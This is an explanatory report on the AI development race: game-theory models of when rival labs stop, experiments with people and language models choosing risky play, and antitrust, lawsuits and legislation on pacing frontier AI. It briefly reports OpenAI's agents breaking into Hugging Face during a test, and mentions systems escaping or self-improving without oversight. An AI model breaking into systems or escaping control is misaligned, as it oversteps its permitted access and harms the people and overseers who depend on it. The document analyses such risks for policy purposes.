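A firm does far better by stopping first than by racing forever, but it does better still by stopping second. The second firm gets ahead in the time it takes to learn that the first has stopped, while the first loses business and remains in danger. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for the other.

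Faster detection reduces this temptation. If the news takes only a month to arrive on average, the first firm to stop gets 9.1 and the second gets 9.6, so a firm gains little by waiting for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the extra time spent racing shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster. If the news takes more than 15 years on average in this example, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race forever.

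### How much trust is enough?

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though it could just be a company that doesn't believe in the danger. Suppose each firm thinks there is some chance that its rival is sensible, meaning it would stop under the right conditions. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive and the other numbers stay the same, the firms' possible levels of trust fall into three zones.

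- Below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, two sensible firms may both stop immediately, but they may also both race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
- Above 17 per cent, stopping first can be worthwhile, so two sensible firms are unlikely to race forever. If each is 50 per cent confident in the other, the chance is at most about 4 per cent.

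These percentages are low because the firms in this example have little to lose by stopping. A firm that stops while its rival keeps racing gives up 0.4 years' worth of profits. If the rival is sensible and stops at the same time, the firm gains 4.5 years' worth compared with waiting for proof. When the technology is less dangerous, racing is worth more, so a firm loses more by stopping alone. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium ends in disaster unless the firms are at least 38 per cent confident in each other.

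A sensible firm can be persuaded to stop if it trusts its rival, but that trust doesn't make the rival sensible. If each firm really has a 50 per cent chance of being sensible, there is a 25 per cent chance that both are. In the other 75 per cent of cases, at least one firm never stops and disaster eventually follows. Holding back in the highest zone of trust is therefore a reasonable bet, but a company that makes it will often lose.

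More transparency can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose each firm is 8 per cent confident that the other is sensible. If news of a stop takes three years on average to arrive, a firm loses so much by waiting for proof that two sensible firms may as well stop together. If the news takes one year, a firm can keep racing until it has proof without losing much. Both firms then wait for proof that never comes, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Once the news takes less than about six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a sensible rival will follow soon enough.

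This is a weak argument for secrecy, because in Fudenberg and Koh's example transparency does this damage only when the firms' confidence in each other is between about 7 and 12 per cent. With more trust than that, faster news only helps. Firms in this model delay stopping because they expect to learn soon whether the rival has stopped, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model they cut safety because they learn how close the race is.

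### Does the danger end when the race does?

If the danger continues after both firms stop, Fudenberg and Koh's answer becomes more like Tan's. A dangerous system might still escape or fall into the wrong hands, for example, even if nobody ever builds a stronger one. A firm can't avoid the danger that already exists, so only the additional danger from going further gives it a reason to stop. It stops when the growth in profits from further progress is no more than

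(yearly rise in the hazard rate) / (r + hazard rate).

Suppose further progress would add 20 per cent a year to a firm's profits, r is 0.1, and continuing would raise the hazard rate by 0.06 a year. If the hazard rate is now 0.1, the formula gives 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so the firm stops. If the hazard rate is now 0.3, the formula gives 0.15, which is less than 0.2, so the firm continues. The firm in greater danger has less to protect because it expects to lose everything soon anyway.

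Tan's conclusions are therefore closer to Fudenberg and Koh's than they first appear. The prospect of a shared disaster deters a company if its own restraint makes the disaster less likely, either directly or because its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions better fit the current situation, in which the leading AI companies are only a few months apart, release new models often and can see some of what their rivals do, and none has yet won the whole market. Tan's would fit better if a company were about to deploy a superintelligence that would leave its rivals with nothing, and were sure that one of them would deploy if it didn't. Trust would be hardest to build at that point, so companies that want to restrain each other should probably start well before then.

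### How people behave in a race

All of these companies calculate perfectly, but real people may not. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The table shows what a player earned in each round, in the experiment's own currency.

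| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. But the winner, or both players in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. So a player who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 45 per cent risk if the maximum was 90 per cent.

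The next table shows what a player could expect to earn from a nine-round race.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe choice against a rival who always chooses Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so they don't face much of a dilemma. At 60 and 90 per cent, they would do much better if both always chose Safe. But even at 90 per cent, a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe, and it carries a risk of only 10 per cent. Each player is therefore tempted to take slightly more risk than the other.

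Participants chose Unsafe often at all three levels of risk: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people who generally dislike risk would behave differently from those who don't. They found neither effect. People chose Unsafe more often at 10 per cent than at the two higher levels, but the researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing the first results.

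The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were a little more than twice as high. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 70 per cent. This matching resembles the plan that supports pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which each firm holds back for as long as the other does, but it also means that one risky choice can lead to many more.

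The experiment gives weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, than for the idea that people copy a rival's risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were one step further behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result barely reached statistical significance, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were no more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that a link between one round and the next doesn't prove that one choice caused the other.

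### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Companies may come to rely on AI for advice about their rivals, so it would be useful to know whether a model would recommend restraint. The table shows how often some of the players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
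| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came very close to the human average, but the models didn't reproduce the variety of human behaviour. Pham and colleagues sorted the players into 11 groups by pattern of play, and humans appeared in all of them. Claude Opus 5's games all fell into just two groups, and in both of these the two players played safe in the first round.

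These percentages don't show how cautious each model is in general, or even that it understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly. But it correctly worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Its choices could also change when the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, depending on which letter meant Safe. The researchers didn't report the same test for the models in the table.

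In races between three, four or five copies of a model, adding competitors had no simple effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

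Neither experiment can settle the disagreement between Tan and Fudenberg and Koh, because a setback in this game harms only the player who suffers it. A player who always chooses Safe and loses a nine-round race to a player who always chooses Unsafe keeps 5.4 units for certain, even if the winner suffers a setback. If a setback wiped out both players, the careful player would expect to keep only about 0.5 units at the 90 per cent level. People might then take more risks, because caution would no longer protect them, or fewer, because each would have a strong reason not to provoke the other.

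## Can AI companies lawfully agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, and a promise between AI companies to slow down might count as such an agreement. A written pact with inspections and penalties would help rivals trust each other, but prosecutors could also use it as evidence of a conspiracy. In September 2026, the heads of four AI companies spoke in favour of a slower pace on the same day, and some of their customers sued six days later.

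### From a staff letter to a three-step plan

By June, Anthropic had already said in an essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay and contrasts this conditional offer with a 2023 open letter that asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused.

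On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). These were tools for slowing down if it ever became necessary, so the signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

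The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said on a podcast that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With today's models, he wrote, even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

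- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer gives outside experts, such as METR's, the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

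Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That waiver would let the companies discuss a speed limit but not necessarily adopt one.

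### What the others promised

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also bring in independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this doesn't commit him to any policy.

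Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would do little to slow the race, since the companies could still use those capabilities internally.

Two of the four companies promised to let evaluators in, but none promised in these statements to train or release models more slowly. Nobody named a maximum speed, a starting date or a penalty. By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, according to Amodei. But thezvi complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

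Giving evaluators even limited access could make it easier for rivals to hold back, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, and a company can do this without making an agreement with a rival. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI didn't need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start giving the public more confidence, and he seems to have had something like this in mind. He is probably right about evaluators, but a joint limit on speed is different because it requires rivals to agree.

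### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Price-fixing is one, and a joint limit on output is another because it has much the same effect. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, the price of bread goes up.

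Joint safety testing doesn't normally limit output. If two AI companies develop a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, both can still sell whatever they like, and each decides alone what to do about a bad result. But if they also agree that neither will release a model until both have passed, a court might see that as a limit on output, because customers may have to wait longer for a product than they would have under competition.

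Companies worry that even the safer kinds of cooperation could attract regulators' attention. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper on antitrust and AI safety, describes this concern inside the labs and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what the law permits. An article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) state publicly that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

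Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on a pause's design. In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers are told and stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes after meeting set safety thresholds. The scheme could take several forms:

| Form of the pause | How a company comes to pause | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
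|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each company triggers the pause | Easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still holds up another's product |
| Formal pact | It has promised the other companies to pause | High, because a court might condemn the pact outright |

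Features such as binding promises, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they would also prove that the companies had an agreement. A voluntary pause is the safest legally, and it might be enough in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Is safety a defence?

The Supreme Court has already rejected a similar argument. An association of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Court called this justification "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers couldn't exempt themselves from that decision.

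AI companies could answer that a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't their customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for this reason, particularly if outsiders monitored the pause and a failed test triggered it. But the engineers lost their case even though a badly designed bridge can also kill people who had no part in hiring the engineer.

The rule against limiting output has some flexibility. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's opinion in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, which says courts "ordinarily" condemn such limits outright. The Court made an exception in that case because teams can't hold a competition without some cooperation. It weighed a limit on televised college football under the rule of reason, but still struck the limit down. AI companies would find it harder to qualify for the exception, since each can produce a model without the others.

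### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that a subscription is worth less if the companies have agreed to improve their products more slowly. Their main evidence of such an agreement is Amodei's essay and the three replies.

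The plaintiffs also say the coordination began with the July letter. Tom's Hardware reports that the complaint cites the letter's reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The employees gave this pressure as their reason for asking for the government's help, but the plaintiffs treat it as evidence that the companies wanted to escape competition.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption, ETV Bharat reports. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The dispute is therefore partly about who should be allowed to decide how fast AI develops.

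On the public evidence, the plaintiffs' case that there was an agreement looks fairly weak. Altman promised to accept evaluators, which isn't a limit on output, and Musk said he expected research to continue. Companies that act alike without agreeing to don't violate Section 1. Private messages between the companies discussing a slower schedule, if any exist, would matter more than posts on X.

It may also be hard to show that subscribers lost anything, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models that autumn. Anthropic's delay in training its next flagship is a better example of a slowdown that could affect customers, but the company announced it more than two months after the suit began and described it as its own decision.

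Damages could still discourage a more explicit pact. Suppose a slowdown reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $2 a month for a year. Subscribers would lose $480 million, and antitrust law triples the damages, so the companies could owe $1.44 billion. Anthropic could pay that out of the money it raised in November. A smaller developer might refuse to join a pact that exposed it to such a claim, even if its lawyers expected to win.

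In October, the parties were still arguing over where the case should be heard. SpaceXAI wanted the judge to separate the claims against it and send them to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a trial. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the judge on 27 October to refuse. Whether the companies made an illegal agreement is a separate question, and a decision on it could take years.

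### Would a waiver help?

The waiver Amodei requested would only partly protect the companies if it came from federal agencies alone. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy, as Felstead notes, and neither do private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

Congress could solve the problem more completely by requiring developers to stop at a certain level of capability, since a company that obeyed such a law would hardly be conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The two agencies have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests that new guidance could describe when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

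President Trump didn't seem eager to help the companies slow down. In response to Amodei's proposal, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware. Alberto also quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who thinks this has little reason to exempt a slowdown from antitrust law, though he might still accept cooperation on security.

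### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The companies best placed to write a slowdown pact could also gain the most from preserving current market positions. Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, the two companies could write a pact that keeps smaller rivals behind and present it as a safety measure. Felstead supports a narrow legal route for cooperation on safety, but wants conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

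How much a pact would protect the leaders depends on what it limits. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some scale of capability, a smaller rival's scores 80, and both normally gain 20 points a year. If the pact limits every company to 5 points a year, the rival stays 20 points behind for as long as the pact lasts. If the limit applies only to models at 100 or above, then after a year the rival is at 100 and the leader is at 105, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5.

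The second design is fairer to smaller companies, but it would leave a closer race if the pact broke down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race is the most dangerous kind. Protecting competition therefore conflicts with protecting safety, even if everyone who designs the pact is honest.

Safety requirements can also favour large companies even if they don't slow anyone down. A $20 million audit would take 0.1 per cent of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $20 billion, but 20 per cent if it were $100 million. A pact could reduce this advantage by requiring full audits only for the most capable models, or by charging companies according to their size.

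### Developers outside the pact

A pact between American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei says any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised "distillation" (training a model on another model's answers).

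He cares so much about the lead because it determines how much extra time a slowdown can give American companies for safety work before Chinese companies catch up. Suppose the Americans are nine months ahead and drop to half speed, while the Chinese continue at full speed. After 18 months, the Americans have made nine months' progress and the Chinese have made 18, so they are level. The slowdown has given the Americans nine extra months, the same as their original lead. The gain is the same at any other reduced speed, because a gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains less time each month.

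If Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China is right, an American slowdown that ended when China caught up would gain 6 to 12 months, while he hopes for a year or two. It could gain more time if chip restrictions slowed Chinese companies, or if those companies rely heavily on copying American models and would have less to copy.

Chinese state media objected to the plan for the opposite reason. Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily* as calling it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". According to Alberto, the *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The measures that would make a slowdown safer for American companies could make China less willing to join one.

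The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss some of the risks. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Axios reported that the countries had also agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence". A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing AI development.

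### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Despite its name, the Accord applies to models that already exist. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump ordered the government on the same day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

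Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
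- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. According to Business Standard, it doesn't name a common auditor or require a particular method of testing. The auditors check only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The Accord also sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model the labs keep racing without one.

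These omissions make the Accord fairly safe under antitrust law. Each company can choose its own auditor and decide for itself what to build and sell. The promise to meet regularly and set standards and best practices is riskier. A common standard for testing would probably be easy to defend, but if the companies used the meetings to agree on release dates, they would again be jointly limiting output. Trump's signature wouldn't protect them as a binding law would.

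In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That would give the audits legal force, but it wouldn't slow anyone down unless lawmakers added a limit on speed.

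## Which public rules would remove the incentive to match?

A law can bind every rival at once and punish any company that breaks it. In the prisoner's dilemma where a company gets 4 by deploying alone and 3 if everyone holds back, a fine worth more than 1 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. That assumes the regulator catches every violation. If it catches only one in four, the fine must be worth more than 4.

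Governments can also change how much of the harm a company pays for, how much it gains by winning, and how much speed costs.

### A minimum that binds everyone

If another company weakens its safeguards, OpenAI's framework might allow OpenAI to weaken its own. A legal minimum would limit how far the first company could go, and so how far others could follow. A pledge can't do this because it binds only the company that made it, and usually only until that company changes its mind.

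The American laws on frontier AI don't set a minimum of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. But each company writes its own framework, so it can include an exception for when rivals are careless. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a frontier developer might gain by launching early. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

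The European Union's AI Act is stronger. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue and to demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. The Act can limit deployment but not speed, and it mostly covers models that companies put on the market.

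For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. If it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, it would expect to pay $375 million, so a violation worth $500 million would still be profitable. Better inspection would help as much as bigger fines. Moving abroad wouldn't exempt the company, because the rules apply to anyone who sells in Europe. It could avoid them only by giving up its European customers.

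### Bills that could stop or slow a model

Three American bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
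- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much goes into developing them.

Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with speed, which the common rule in Gan's model limits. It would also cover internal use, which rivals can't easily see. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs complete the whole takeoff in that time. The Commerce Secretary could at least order emergency halts almost immediately.

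Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned at least $500 million from outside users in the previous year.

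These thresholds would protect small developers from rules that only large companies could afford to follow, which partly answers the worry that large companies will use regulation to shut out competitors. But a new system has no earnings from the year before, so it might escape the rules when people know least about it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

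A federal law could lower the minimum standard if it replaced stricter state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. The three Commerce Department bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But overriding a presidential veto requires two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees some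 support in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Asking a court for a freeze

Four nonprofits tried a faster route on 12 November, when the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (SpaceX's AI division) in San Francisco Superior Court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of violating California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers.

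The nonprofits want the court to ban each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the order they seek would also stop work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight.

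Such an order would work much like a common rule for the five companies. None could fall behind the other four by obeying it, and they wouldn't need an agreement that might violate antitrust law. But it would keep the leader in first place among the five, while Chinese companies and smaller American ones could keep going. The court would also have to decide whether a new model is "more capable" if it is better at programming but worse at something else.

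An order against a single company would do less to relieve the pressure. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI, seeking limits on its work on self-improving AI. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* quotes OpenAI's reply to Florida, in which the company called for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company." OpenAI has an obvious interest in this position, but Gan's model partly supports it. In the model, when one lab slows down alone, the danger falls only about a quarter as much as under the common rule.

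The nonprofits had asked for an order but had not received one by mid-November, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. There was no news of a ruling in the following weeks.

### When does punishing a careless developer help?

Regulation can also hold back useful work. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. A developer that ignores safety works faster and saves money, but it might suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned.

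In what Han calls an "early" race, the final prize is close enough to matter far more than any income along the way. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a month when spread over the length of a safe race, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers get 50 a month each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins sooner, so its prize is worth 150 a month if it avoids a setback, and the safe one gets almost nothing. Two unsafe developers share the 150. The table shows what one developer can expect.

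| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Safe |

When the chance of a setback is 20 per cent, developers do better if they all take the risk, so a rule against it makes them worse off. At 50 or 70 per cent they would do better if they were all safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads, so a rule helps. At 90 per cent they learn to be safe without one. If unsafe developers are s times as fast, a rule helps when the chance of a setback is between

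1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s),

which is between 33 and 78 per cent in this example. With more competitors in each race, that range extends upwards, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

In the 70 per cent row, a developer facing a safe rival does better by being safe too. But against an unsafe rival, a safe developer gets almost nothing, while an unsafe one gets 22.5. A developer equally likely to meet either kind therefore does better on average by being unsafe. This is an assurance game, so a rule could help just by convincing each developer that the others will be safe.

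The size of the penalty matters too. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer caught ignoring safety loses its income for that stage of the race. They find that this penalty hardly matters in an early race, even if the developer also loses its income from every later stage. If companies are racing for something as valuable as superintelligence, a fine based on this year's revenue could also be too small to deter them. Taking away the prize, or limiting speed directly, would work better.

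In a "late" race, the prize is so distant that ordinary sales matter more, and the same penalty can make developers too cautious. Suppose two developers share a market worth 4, safety costs each 1, and the chance of a setback is 20 per cent. If inspectors catch half of all violations, safe behaviour spreads and each developer earns 1. Without inspections, both would take the risk and earn 1.6 on average. Han and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging risk in cases like this.

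That advice is reasonable for a product whose failure mostly hurts its maker, but it would be reckless for a system that could kill people, because the model's welfare measure counts only the developers' own payoffs. With the numbers in the table, following it would leave a 30 per cent chance of disaster unregulated. A much smaller chance is enough to justify a rule once the harm to everyone else is counted.

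### Why liability fails for the biggest losses

Liability makes companies take this harm into account by charging them for it afterwards. According to Athrappully, the nonprofits cite a California law that stops developers from using their AI's autonomy as a defense. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

Liability could work well for a stolen database or a damaged factory. It fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, or when a disaster kills everyone and nobody is left to sue. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is considering a launch with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to lose only $500 million. It will launch for any gain above that.

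Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that had to pay the full $1 trillion would charge at least $10 billion for the risk. But insurers can run out of money too. Athrappully reports that the nonprofits' complaint cites a filing in which Anthropic told investors that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If insurers could pay only $200 billion, a fair premium would be $2 billion, and the company would still ignore most of the danger.

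Courts could instead charge extra for small accidents that reveal the same carelessness. Suppose the launch also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a minor accident. To make the company count the missing $9.5 billion, a court would have to add $47.5 billion to the damages for that accident, which is nearly everything the company owns. A smaller penalty would still make the company more careful, but would leave much of the danger uncounted.

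Even perfect liability wouldn't end the race. It would make labs count all the danger from their own research, but they would still compete for the prize, as they do in Gan's model.

### Giving away part of the prize

The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied reduces the reward for winning the race. Developers who sign it pledge to donate part of any enormous profits they make. A company risks nothing by signing first, because the pledges take effect only if every competitor signs and one of them later makes such profits.

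The reason companies might sign is clearest before anyone knows who is ahead. Suppose two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. On a scale where 0 is a disaster and 1 is winning safely, each expects about 0.58 from racing. If both pledge to donate the whole prize, neither gains by cutting safety, and each expects 1 − d, where d is how bad it considers a donation compared with a disaster. Signing is rational if d is below about 0.42. With five companies, the limit rises to about 0.67 because the race is more dangerous.

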